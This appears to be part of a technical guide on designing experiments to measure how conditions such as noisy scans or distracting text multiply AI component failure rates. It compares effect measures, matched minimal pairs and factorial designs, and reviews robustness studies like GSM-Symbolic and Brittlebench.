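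| New base rate | Same risk ratio | Same odds ratio | Same risk difference | Same survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

**The case for the odds ratio.** Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to stop using the risk ratio in trials. Their first premise is that a measure of effect should reflect only the strength of the link between exposure and outcome, not how common the outcome is. They then treat the exposure like a diagnostic test whose accuracy stays the same as a disease becomes more common. That means they vary how common the outcome is while holding fixed the share of people exposed, both among those with the outcome and among those without it. In their invented example, 77%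 of people with lung cancer smoke ten or more cigarettes a day, against 58% of people without it. The odds ratio is then 2.4 at any prevalence, while the risk ratio is 2.2 if 10% of people have cancer and 1.1 if 90% do.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is hard to defend for an experiment. The engineer decides how many invoices get a second amount, but the share of failures that have one is a result and could well change with the base rate. Holding both shares fixed is the same as assuming a constant odds ratio. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* and call the reasoning circular.

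Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. Among trials with similar odds ratios, the risk ratio moved toward 1 as the outcome became more common. The second finding follows from arithmetic. Likewise, if the risk ratio is held at 2, the odds ratio rises from 2.04 at a base rate of 2% to 6 at a base rate of 40%. The first finding is weak evidence that a treatment keeps its odds ratio in different populations, because the analysis mixed trials of unrelated treatments. Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly by examining how both ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses, each of which gathers trials on one topic, and they reject the claim that odds ratios are portable. An earlier reply, Xiao, Chen and colleagues' *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, recommended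 a model that estimates the risks in the treated and untreated groups jointly. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) restated the position of Doi's side.

Doi is still right that a large risk ratio can't stay constant across very different base rates, because it would eventually predict probabilities above 1, which a constant odds ratio never does. For example, a risk ratio of 5 is impossible when the base rate is above 20%. But this doesn't show that the odds ratio stays constant.

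**The case for counting successes.** Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revive a proposal that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps made in 1958. They recommend the risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk and the survival ratio for treatments that increase it, a combination known as the switch relative risk. Their argument starts from how a harmful treatment works. Some people have a trait, which Huitfeldt and colleagues call a switch, that makes the treatment harm them. A gene for penicillin allergy is an example. The survival ratio equals the share of people without the switch, and stays constant across populations, if three premises hold:

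- The treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone.
- Having the switch is unrelated to a person's other causes of the outcome.
- The switch is equally common in the populations compared.

The choice of measure can change a decision. An Israeli study estimated a risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a Covid-19 vaccine. For a patient with a baseline risk of 1%, that ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, predicts about 1.003%.

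For the invoice reader, a switch might be a layout that puts the old balance where the model expects the total. If the second amount causes errors only on invoices with that layout, and the layout is equally common among clean and noisy scans, the second amount will spoil about 2% of otherwise correct readings whatever the base rate. Independence fails if noise also makes the model easier to distract, because the same weakness would then cause both kinds of failure. Huitfeldt and colleagues also suggest that such switches should be common in humans because of how we evolved. Our ancestors never encountered penicillin, so natural selection didn't remove genes that make it harmful. No such argument applies to a language model, so an engineer needs evidence from the model itself.

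Huitfeldt and colleagues add an argument against the odds ratio. If an effect is stable because two populations have the same mix of switches, it should also be the same in the two populations combined. The odds ratio meets this condition only if the treatment does nothing or the populations already have identical risks, as the drop from 4 to 2.2 illustrates. The argument assumes that stability comes from switches. If a condition instead makes every item harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the odds ratio is by definition the same for every item, although the odds ratio calculated from average error rates still depends on the mix of items.

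Carrying an effect from one population to another can require less information if the effect is expressed as a risk difference. Colnet and colleagues split each person's risk into a baseline and a change caused by the treatment. If that split is a good description, a researcher can carry over the risk difference after adjusting only for characteristics that alter the change and are more common in one population. Other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that affect only the baseline, some of which may not have been measured.

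For yes-or-no outcomes, an exposure can't add the same amount of risk at every base rate. In an example from Colnet and colleagues, someone with a baseline risk $b$ of dying plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. The bullet changes the outcome only if the person would otherwise have lived, so the total risk is $b + (1-b)/6$. The risk difference, $(1-b)/6$, shrinks as $b$ grows, but the survival ratio is always 5/6. For harmful exposures like this, Colnet and colleagues arrive at the survival ratio, as do Huitfeldt and colleagues.

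At the low failure rates that most AI components need to reach, the risk ratio and the odds ratio give nearly the same prediction, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more whether a condition multiplies the failure rate or adds a fixed number of percentage points to it. In the table above, at a base rate of 0.5%, multiplying predicts a failure rate of 1.0% and adding predicts 2.5%. Medical researchers argue about this second choice partly because few trials are large enough to estimate the risk in every subgroup. An engineer can add the second amount to both clean and noisy scans and see which measure changes least, although a measure that holds across scan quality may not hold for handwriting.

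Whichever measure the engineer carries over, the prediction also needs a base rate from the new setting. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) applied results from a lung-screening trial to a national health survey. The assumption that trial participants and survey respondents with the same characteristics had the same risk led to an underestimate of six-year mortality by about 7%. When the researchers assumed only that the risk ratio carried over, they could use the survey's own baseline. The estimated risk ratio was nearly the same under both assumptions. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) points out that the probabilities depend on the same population characteristics under any measure, and that the choice of measure only affects how that dependence is split between the base rate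 and the effect.

### What to report

The engineer should report the number of runs, the number of failures and the failure rate for every cell (combination of levels tested), plus one ratio named in the plan. For the invoice study, the report would give 20 wrong amounts in 1,000 invoices without a second amount (2.0%), 40 in 1,000 with one (4.0%), and a risk ratio of 2.0 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.4. Readers can calculate any other measure from the rates, but not from the ratio alone. If the ratio comes from a model with item effects, the engineer should also state whether it applies to a given item or to the average over a stated mix of items.

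The risk ratio works well when every cell has a failure rate of a few percent, since people understand it and it fits the formulas of human reliability analysis. When some cells fail 20% or 50% of the time, the odds ratio is safer for calculation, and reporting the failure rates beside it keeps readers from mistaking it for a multiplier. The engineer has to choose the measure beforehand because the finding can depend on it. On the printed and handwritten invoices of the previous section, the second amount added two points to both failure rates, but the risk ratio was 3 for print and 1.2 for handwriting. Someone choosing afterwards could use the difference to report that handwriting doesn't change the effect, or the ratio to report that handwriting nearly removes it.

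## Testing one condition with matched pairs of inputs

So far, the invoice study has compared invoices that lack a second amount with different invoices that have one. Random assignment makes that comparison fair on average, but one group can still get more hard invoices by chance. The engineer can remove this source of error by testing the component on two versions of every invoice, one with a second amount and one without. Two versions of an item that differ only in the condition under test form a minimal pair.

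### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of invoices from the population that the claim is about.
2. Make a copy of each invoice and change only the condition. Here, the engineer prints last month's balance, marked as paid, in an empty part of the page.
3. Ask a clerk to confirm the amount payable in both versions before the model sees either.
4. Run both versions in random order on the same configuration, several times each if the budget allows. Random order spreads any change on the provider's servers over both versions.
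5. Compare the results within each pair. With several runs per version, first average the runs, so that each invoice contributes one difference. Ten runs of one invoice are not ten invoices.

### A worked example

Suppose the engineer runs 2,000 invoices once in each version, with these illustrative results:

| | Correct without the second amount | Wrong without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with it | 1,900 | 20 | 1,920 |
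| Wrong with it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

The failure rate is 80/2,000 = 4% with the second amount and 40/2,000 = 2% without it, so the risk ratio is 2.0. Let $a$ be the number of invoices that fail in both versions, $b$ the number that fail only with the second amount, and $c$ the number that fail only without it. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{(a+b)(a+c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{80}{80\times 40}} = 0.158$$

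and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. Two separate groups of 2,000 invoices with the same failure rates would give 1.4 to 2.9. They would need about 46% more runs to match the precision of the pairs, and more than twice as many invoices with a confirmed answer.

Pairing helps because some invoices are hard in either version. If the sample contains too many of them, both failure rates rise together and their ratio changes little. With separate groups, the surplus hard invoices might all end up in one group. But if failures in the two versions were independent, only one or two invoices would fail in both, and the interval would be as wide as with separate groups.

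McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be chance. If the second amount had no effect, an invoice that failed in only one version would be equally likely to fail in either. There are 80 such invoices, and they split 60 to 20. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{80} = 20$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 100,000 studies. All the evidence comes from those 80 invoices, so measuring rare failures requires large samples, as a later section explains.

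Dividing 60 by 20 gives another ratio, the within-pair odds ratio of 3. To see why it is an odds ratio, suppose that invoice $i$ has odds of failure $o_i$ without the second amount and $\theta o_i$ with it, and that the two runs are independent. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{fails only with it})}{P(\text{fails only without it})} = \frac{\theta o_i/[(1+\theta o_i)(1+o_i)]}{o_i/[(1+\theta o_i)(1+o_i)]} = \theta$$

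The difficulty of the invoice cancels out, so $b/c$ estimates the odds ratio for a given invoice. The risk ratio is lower, at (20 + 60)/(20 + 20) = 2, because it includes the 20 invoices that fail either way. The odds ratio from the totals is only 2.04, because averaging over easy and hard items moves an odds ratio toward 1, as in the previous section.

### Rerunning the unedited invoice

Twenty invoices failed only without the second amount. The second amount may have helped the model on some of them, but the model may also answer differently from run to run. The engineer can check by running the clean versions again. Suppose 16 invoices fail both times, 24 only the first time and 24 only the second. Then 48 invoices change their result with no edit, compared with 80 when the engineer adds the second amount. A report that "the second amount changed the result for 4% of invoices" would exaggerate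 its effect, since 2.4% change anyway. The difference between the two failure rates doesn't have this problem, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

Reruns also show why the engineer should keep every invoice in the study. Suppose that, to save money, the engineer adds the second amount only to the 1,960 invoices that the model read correctly the first time. Sixty of these (3.1%) fail with the edit, and 24 (1.2%) fail in a rerun without it. Comparing the 60 failures with the original zero would make any edit seem harmful, because these invoices can only get worse. Comparing 60 with 24 is fairer, but the resulting ratio of 2.5 applies only to invoices that the model tends to get right.

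### Checking the edit

An edit usually changes more than the condition. Printing an old balance, for example, also makes the page fuller and gives the model more text to read. Even text that adds no new information can change accuracy. *Think Fast* (2026) studied how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. It reports that, on a set of causal reasoning questions, repeating the question 50 times raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 8.5, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change.

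The engineer can check for this with a neutral edit, a change of the same size that leaves out the condition. For the invoice, this could be a line of the same length, in the same place, giving the office's opening hours. If 2.6% of invoices fail with that line, then 0.6 of the two extra percentage points come from adding any line at all, and the multiplier for the old balance itself is 4.0/2.6, or about 1.5.

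An edit can also change the correct answer. In *Brittlebench*, a large study of small edits to benchmark questions, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check 2,400 edited questions for lost information. GPT-5 flagged only five, including cases where an edit had split the phrase "greater than". Three experts who checked a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases. But if GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the other 6% must be questions that the experts considered damaged. Such a rate would invalidate the invoice study. Even if only 1% of the edits changed the amount payable and the answer key stayed the same, correct readings of those invoices would count as failures and could account for half of the measured effect. At a minimum, clerks should check the 100 invoices that failed in either version, without knowing which version failed.

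Unnatural text can cause failures that would rarely occur in use. Romanou and colleagues tested word-level edits, such as typos and split words, on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then would not run, so the success rate of one model, Qwen-32B, fell from 37% to 1%. The default typo setting was also severe, with every word having a 50% chance of being selected. A multiplier from such a test is a poor guide to how occasional typos affect error rates.

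One version of an edit may have a different effect from the others. When Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. New lines in the same places reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, and spaces did not reduce it. The engineer should therefore write several versions of the old balance, with different wordings and positions, assign them at random, and report the result for each.

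### Earlier tests with edited questions

Two 2020 projects, CheckList and contrast sets, helped make small edits to inputs a common way to test language models. CheckList included edits that should leave the correct answer unchanged, while contrast sets used edits that usually change it.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a variant, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, the added clause says that five of them are smaller than average, and some models wrongly subtracted those five from the total.

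The table converts three of the published scores into error rates:

| Model | Errors without the clause | Errors with it | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 36.9% | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| o1-preview | 7.3% | 22.6% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 19.3% | 82.0% | 4.2 | 19.0 |

The clause raises GPT-4o's error rate the most when measured by the risk ratio, and Phi-3-mini's the most when measured by the odds ratio. The test had no neutral clause for comparison, but another variant added a clause that does affect the answer. GPT-4o's error rate was 6.1% on that variant and o1-preview's was 4.6%, so extra length alone can't explain the large increases for those two models. Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about kiwis. One question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably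 think the donation was meant to count. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The more general claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that models do worse when only names and numbers change, has weaker support. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 50 new sets with its score on the 100 original questions, and treated the original score as exact. One model, Gemma2-9B, scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79% on the new versions. But a score of 87% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant when this uncertainty is included.

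Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with an analysis that groups each original question with its variants. Only eight models showed a significant change, though the other 12 could still have declines too small to detect with 100 templates. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed half of the remaining significant effects. This fits the finding in *GSM-Symbolic* that scores stayed much closer to the original scores when only the names changed. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to the table above.

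### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though their developers have since released others. They applied four kinds of edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and two sets of open questions: changes to words, characters added at the end of the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows error-rate multipliers calculated from the average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

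| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen-8B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Runs of extra spaces in the text | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| Paraphrase with different words | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| *Error rate with no edit* | *21.4%* | *26.0%* | *21.5%* | *56.5%* |

None of these edits has a single multiplier that would suit all four models. Differences like these can also change which model looks best. Among the six open-weight models in the study, a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

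The headline figures in *Brittlebench* are larger than the drop from a typical edit because Romanou and colleagues report the most harmful edit in each group. For changes to words, Claude's reported drop is 6.5 points, but its average drop over the six edits in that group is 3.2. The confidence intervals are also wide because they reflect variation across only six benchmarks. GPT-5's worst drop from changes to words is 9.3 points, with an interval of 4.1 to 17.2.

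Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the edits. If a model answers question $i$ correctly in a share $s_i$ of its versions, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s_i) + \operatorname{mean}\left[s_i(1-s_i)\right]$$

The variance of $s_i$ is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The mean of $s_i(1-s_i)$ is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. Romanou and colleagues attribute this second part to the edits. It made up about half of the total variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was over half for MMLU and GPQA, two widely used exams, while differences between questions accounted for most of the variance in the other four benchmarks.

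These shares don't measure how harmful an edit is. In the invoice example, the second amount doubles the failure rate, and the formula attributes 34% of the variance to it. But applying the formula to two runs of the clean invoices gives 31%, so most of the share comes from the model answering differently on each run. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe their shares as upper bounds. They set Claude's temperature to zero, which should reduce variation between runs but may not remove it. Harsher edits would also have raised the shares.

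*Brittlebench* uses McNemar's test to check whether Claude does better when it reasons step by step. In 83,870 comparisons, Claude was correct only with reasoning in 3,413 and only without it in 1,454. The test statistic is 788, after a correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts. The comparisons probably include several edited versions of the same questions. If so, they are not independent and the statistic is too high, but a split this uneven is still hard to explain by chance.

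Reasoning lowered the base error rate but barely changed the factor by which edits multiplied it. Edits raised the error rate from 7.0% to 9.4% with reasoning and from 8.0% to 10.8% without it, a factor of about 1.3 in both cases. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning also gives slight protection against edits, since accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it, but this difference mostly reflects the lower base rate.

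### When pairs aren't possible

Programmers, like simulator crews, remember tasks they have done, so studies of people working with a model often need a separate group for each condition. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) randomly assigned 72 people to three ways of preparing a Python task for GPT-4o. The first group could start prompting immediately. The second first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. The third had to write a much fuller specification, including invariants (rules that must hold in every valid run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways to break ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

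| Preparation | Average tests failed, of 33 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 21.5 | 1 |
| Short template | 19.7 | 0.91 |
| Full specification | 11.4 | 0.53 |

The full specification helped most with rules that the task description did not state. The failure rate on tests of invariants fell from 93% to 31%, while the rate on tests of constraints fell only from 76% to 51%.

The evidence for the overall effect is mixed. A direct comparison of the three groups found a highly significant difference. In a model that adjusted for the task, the full specification had a multiplier of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93), which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That correction seems too pessimistic. The published averages and test statistic imply a standard deviation of about five failed tests within each group, so chance would rarely produce a gap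 of ten between groups of 24 people.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. People who wrote a full specification also spent time thinking about the problem, and Onagh and Nayebi attribute the effect to this whole process, not only to the text. Their estimates for individual parts of a specification have a similar problem. For example, programs did worse when the specification included acceptance criteria. But the short template asked for these and the full one, as printed, did not, so the result may just reflect the difference between the groups that used each template.

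Minimal pairs could isolate the effect of the text. An engineer could delete the invariants from one copy of each of the 24 full specifications, and delete an equally long but unimportant passage from another copy. The model could then write each program many times from every version, with no person involved.

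## Testing several conditions at once

Some invoices will have both a second amount and a noisy scan. An analyst with a table of multipliers would estimate their failure rate by multiplying two effects that the engineer measured separately. To find out whether that estimate is accurate, the engineer has to test invoices that have both.

### The full factorial design

A full factorial design includes every combination of the levels. Two conditions with two levels each make four cells. Suppose the engineer assigns 20,000 invoices at random, 5,000 to each cell, and counts the wrong amounts (illustrative figures):

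| | Clean scan | Noisy scan |
|---|---|---|
| No second amount | 100 (2%) | 300 (6%) |
| Second amount | 200 (4%) | 400 (8%) |

The main effect of a condition is its average effect over the levels of the other conditions. For the second amount, the engineer compares the 10,000 invoices in the bottom row (6% wrong) with the 10,000 in the top row (4% wrong), a difference of 2 percentage points. For noise, the engineer compares the right column (7%) with the left (3%), a difference of 4 points. Both comparisons use all 20,000 runs. Changing one condition at a time would take 30,000 runs for comparisons of the same size, because it needs three groups of 10,000 (neither condition, only the second amount, only noise).

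The saving grows with the number of conditions. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes the IMPROVE-2 depression trial, which needed 632 participants to test seven components of a therapy together. Seven separate trials of that size would need 4,424 participants.

A main effect depends on the mix of cells in the design, and in this design half the scans are noisy. As a ratio, the main effect of the second amount is 6/4 = 1.5, which is too low for clean scans (2.0) and too high for noisy ones (1.33).

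Changing one condition at a time has a worse fault than its cost, because it never produces an invoice with both conditions. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, provide an extreme case. They wrote simple programs with known weaknesses and ran them on generated tasks of eight steps, in which each step depends on a stored number that may have changed since the start. Their full design had 192 cells, with 256 tasks per cell and eight programs, or 393,216 runs. One program could remember only two numbers:

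| | One number to track | Eight numbers to track |
|---|---|---|
| Current numbers shown after each step | 100% success | 100% success |
| Current numbers not shown | 100% success | About 1% success |

A tester who started from the top left cell and changed one condition at a time would conclude that neither condition matters. The result also can't be expressed as a multiple of the base failure rate, because that rate is zero. Anand and colleagues built the program to fail in this way, so the result is a check on the method, not a discovery about AI.

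### Whether the multipliers multiply

On invoices with one condition, the second amount has a multiplier of 2 and noise has a multiplier of 3. The four measures from the section on effect measures predict different failure rates for invoices with both:

| Assumption | Predicted rate with both | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratios multiply | 2% × 2 × 3 = 12% | 8% |
| Odds ratios multiply | 11.5% | 8% |
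| Risk differences add | 2% + 2 + 4 = 8% | 8% |
| Survival ratios multiply | 7.9% | 8% |

The same data therefore show an interaction on the ratio scale and none on the difference scale. The engineer can measure the interaction on the ratio scale by dividing the multiplier for noisy scans by the multiplier for clean ones:

$$\frac{0.08/0.06}{0.04/0.02} = 0.67$$

If the conditions' effects multiplied, the ratio would be 1. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.51 to 0.88, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 1. On the difference scale, the interaction is 0, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 invoices per cell, the interval for the ratio would be 0.36 to 1.24, which includes 1, so the engineer couldn't rule out multiplication. A later section covers how many runs are needed to measure an interaction.

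The second amount adds two points to the failure rate on both clean and noisy scans, so an interaction below 1 doesn't mean that noise protects the model from it. We would expect this pattern if the two conditions caused failures through separate mechanisms, as in the argument for the survival ratio. The interaction would equal 1 only if the second amount added six points on noisy scans, three times as many as on clean ones.

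If a table lists only "second amount, 2" and "noisy scan, 3", a reader who multiplies them would overestimate the failure rate for both together by half. A manager planning repairs would also expect removing the second amount from noisy scans to lower the failure rate by six percentage points, when the true gain is two. The error grows quickly as conditions accumulate. If five conditions each added two points to a base rate of 2%, each would have a multiplier of 2, and an invoice with all five would fail 12% of the time, whereas multiplying would give 64%.

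The engineer can correct the table by giving the pair its own multiplier of 4, or by listing the second multiplier twice, as 2.0 for clean scans and 1.33 for noisy ones. Adding percentage points would also fit these four cells, but a fit for one pair of conditions is weak evidence that effects add in other pairs. Boring and Blackman left this question open for SPAR-H. For an AI component, the engineer can answer it by testing each pair, starting with those that occur most often in use.

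### Running every version of each item

The engineer can extend a minimal pair to four versions of the same invoice: neither condition, only the first, only the second, and both. Statisticians call this blocking by item, and it has the same advantage as pairing. For each invoice, the engineer takes the result with both conditions, subtracts the two results with one condition alone, and adds the result with neither. The average of these numbers is the interaction on the difference scale. To get a confidence interval on the ratio scale that accounts for the blocking, the engineer can draw whole invoices at random with replacement many times and recalculate the ratio each time.

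Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, used this design to compare two tools for repairing faulty programs for Huawei's AI chips, their own Debug-Agent and Huawei's CANNBot. They ran each tool with two language models on the same 27 programs, once per cell. The table shows how many of the 27 repairs failed:

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Debug-Agent | 6 | 9 |
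| CANNBot | 11 | 15 |

Debug-Agent succeeded on 20.4 percentage points more programs than CANNBot, averaged over the two models. Kimi K3 succeeded on 13.0 points more than Qwen, averaged over the tools. The interaction was 3.7 points, or one program. Given the 6 failures in the best cell, we would expect 14 in the worst cell if the two effects added and 16.5 if they multiplied. The worst cell had 15, but 27 programs are far too few to tell whether the effects add or multiply. Sun and colleagues present these effects as descriptive, and none of their four paired comparisons reached statistical significance.

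### A half fraction of four conditions

Each additional two-level condition doubles the number of cells, so four conditions need 16 and seven need 128. In a fractional factorial design, the engineer runs a chosen part of them. Let A be the second amount, B the noisy scan, C French labels in place of English ones, and D an attached page of terms and conditions. To choose eight of the 16 cells, the engineer writes out all combinations of A, B and C, with + for present and − for absent, and sets D to the product of the three signs. Purdue University's *2k−p Factorial Design* (2006) lists the resulting cells, to which the last column adds invented failure rates:

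| A: second amount | B: noisy scan | C: French labels | D: terms page | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 2% |
| + | − | − | + | 4% |
| − | + | − | + | 6% |
| + | + | − | − | 8% |
| − | − | + | + | 2% |
| + | − | + | − | 4% |
| − | + | + | − | 6% |
| + | + | + | + | 8% |

Each condition is present in four cells and absent in four, and every other condition is equally common in both groups. The product of the four signs is + in every row. Statisticians write this as the defining relation I = ABCD, where I stands for a column of plus signs. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BCD, because a sign times itself is always +. The full list of effects that the engineer can't tell apart, called aliases, is

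$$A=BCD,\quad B=ACD,\quad C=ABD,\quad D=ABC,\quad AB=CD,\quad AC=BD,\quad AD=BC$$

For example, whenever A and B have the same sign in the table, so do C and D. Any comparison that measures the interaction of A and B therefore also measures the interaction of C and D.

This matters for multipliers because two different sets of them can produce the same eight invented rates. The rates fit the earlier results exactly if French labels and the terms page have no effect. The second amount then has a multiplier of 2, noise has a multiplier of 3, and the pair has a multiplier of 4, where multiplication predicts 6. But the same rates would also arise if the second amount and noise had multipliers of 1.63 and 2.45, which do multiply to 4, while French labels or the terms page alone raised the failure rate by 22% and the two together cancelled out. The cancelling effect seems far-fetched, but testing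 more invoices in these eight cells could never rule it out. Adding a ninth cell with only a second amount could, because the failure rate there would be 4.0% under the first explanation and 3.3% under the second.

A half fraction uses half the cells of a full factorial design, but it needs about as many runs to estimate a main effect with the same precision. With 8,000 invoices, the engineer can put 500 in each of 16 cells or 1,000 in each of eight, and either way each main effect compares 4,000 invoices with 4,000. Chen (2026) proves the general result in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*. Each cell in a half fraction has twice the weight in the estimate, which quadruples its contribution to the variance, but it also has twice as many runs, which halves that contribution. Because there are half as many cells, the total variance is the same on average. However,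 Chen finds a small gain in true precision if the aliased effects vary from item to item, though the usual standard errors don't reflect it.

The half fraction uses eight cells instead of sixteen. If the engineer blocks by item, 500 invoices need 4,000 versions rather than the 8,000 in the full design. That halves the runs and the clerks' checks, but each main effect then rests on half as many results. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment on product stability that used the same eight cells. Each run required a fresh batch at a set temperature and concentration. Runs may be nearly as costly for an AI agent that takes hours over one task.

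### When a screen is enough

An engineer with many candidate conditions can use a fractional design as a screen to find the few worth studying. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* describes fractional designs as appropriate only if interactions are negligible compared with the main effects. Whether they are negligible depends on the scale, so the engineer should choose the scale before running the screen. On any scale, a screen is enough to drop conditions with small effects and rank those with large ones. The engineer must then run a full design over the remaining conditions if they want to publish multipliers for others to combine, if one of the aliased pairs shows a clear effect, or if the screen left out the combinations that matter most in use.

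A fraction's resolution describes how severe its aliasing is. The eight cells above have resolution IV, which separates main effects from two-way interactions but not two-way interactions from one another. Five conditions in 16 cells can reach resolution V, where two-way interactions are mixed only with three-way ones.

Two studies of how to train small language models used this 16-cell design differently. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used it only to estimate main effects, kept four of the five factors, and left interactions to a separate follow-up. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimated all ten two-way interactions from the 16 configurations, with two training runs each, and warned that a small measured effect could be two large effects with opposite signs largely cancelling out. Its 16 configurations left out the one with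 all five factors switched off. An engineer who needs a base rate would do better with the other 16 of the 32 possible configurations, which include it.

If a screen gives a surprising result, the engineer can run the missing half. *Generators and defining relationships* recommends this when an effect has the opposite sign to the one expected. Suppose the second amount seems to add three points in one half and one point in the other. The aliased interaction, BCD, is added to the main effect in one half and subtracted from it in the other. The main effect is therefore the average, two points, and BCD contributes half the difference, one point. Chen shows that two halves planned in advance are equivalent to a full design if the results don't depend on when they were run. That condition would fail if the provider updated its model between the two halves.

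Unfinished designs cause another kind of aliasing. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations, chosen by computer to suit conditions with unequal numbers of levels. Because of rate limits and repeated database resets, the researchers ran only 167. They report that they could still estimate 28 two-way interactions, but one condition lost one of its four levels. Running the configurations in random order makes an early stop less likely to remove a whole level.

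### The half fraction in the workflow audit

Anand and colleagues also tried the eight-cell design on a language model, which GitHub Copilot selected automatically and recorded as GPT-6 Luna. They ran two tasks in each cell, and the model completed eight of the 16.

| Condition | Completed at low level | Completed at high level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest chain of dependent steps (2 or 8) | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −25 points |
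| Options at each step (2 or 8) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +50 points |
| Numbers to track (1 or 8) | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +25 points |
| Current numbers shown (no or yes) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +50 points |

The model appears to do better when it has more wrong options to choose from and more numbers to track. Anand and colleagues call the sample "too small for reliable uncertainty estimates" and don't interpret the direction of the effects. If the 16 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of 50 points or more about 13% of the time for any one condition, and testing four conditions makes at least one such gap more likely.

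Aliasing is a separate problem, and running more tasks in the same cells wouldn't solve it. The estimate for chain length is mixed with the three-way interaction of the other conditions. Researchers usually assume that three-way interactions are tiny, but this one was about 95 points on one of the programs in the full design. An interaction of that size would shift the estimate for chain length by about 24 points, nearly as much as the −25 in the table. That program was built to have two weaknesses, and a language model may behave quite differently. Still, a main-effects screen is risky for tasks where one mistake ends the run.

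A full factorial design can also fail to measure the conditions' effects if the model fails every task. Anand and colleagues ran all 32 combinations of five conditions on a small local model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with eight tasks per combination. The model failed all 256 runs, so every estimated effect was zero, with a confidence interval of zero width. A short pilot of the easiest and hardest combinations would show whether the model's success rate leaves room for the conditions to raise or lower it.

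### Drawing the combinations at random

In one kind of survey experiment, researchers show each person a fictional job applicant with a randomly chosen age, education and experience. The engineer can similarly toss a coin to decide whether each condition applies to each invoice. With seven conditions and 6,400 invoices, each of the 128 combinations would appear about 50 times. The engineer would estimate each main effect by comparing about 3,200 invoices with the other 3,200, and each two-way interaction by comparing four groups of about 1,600.

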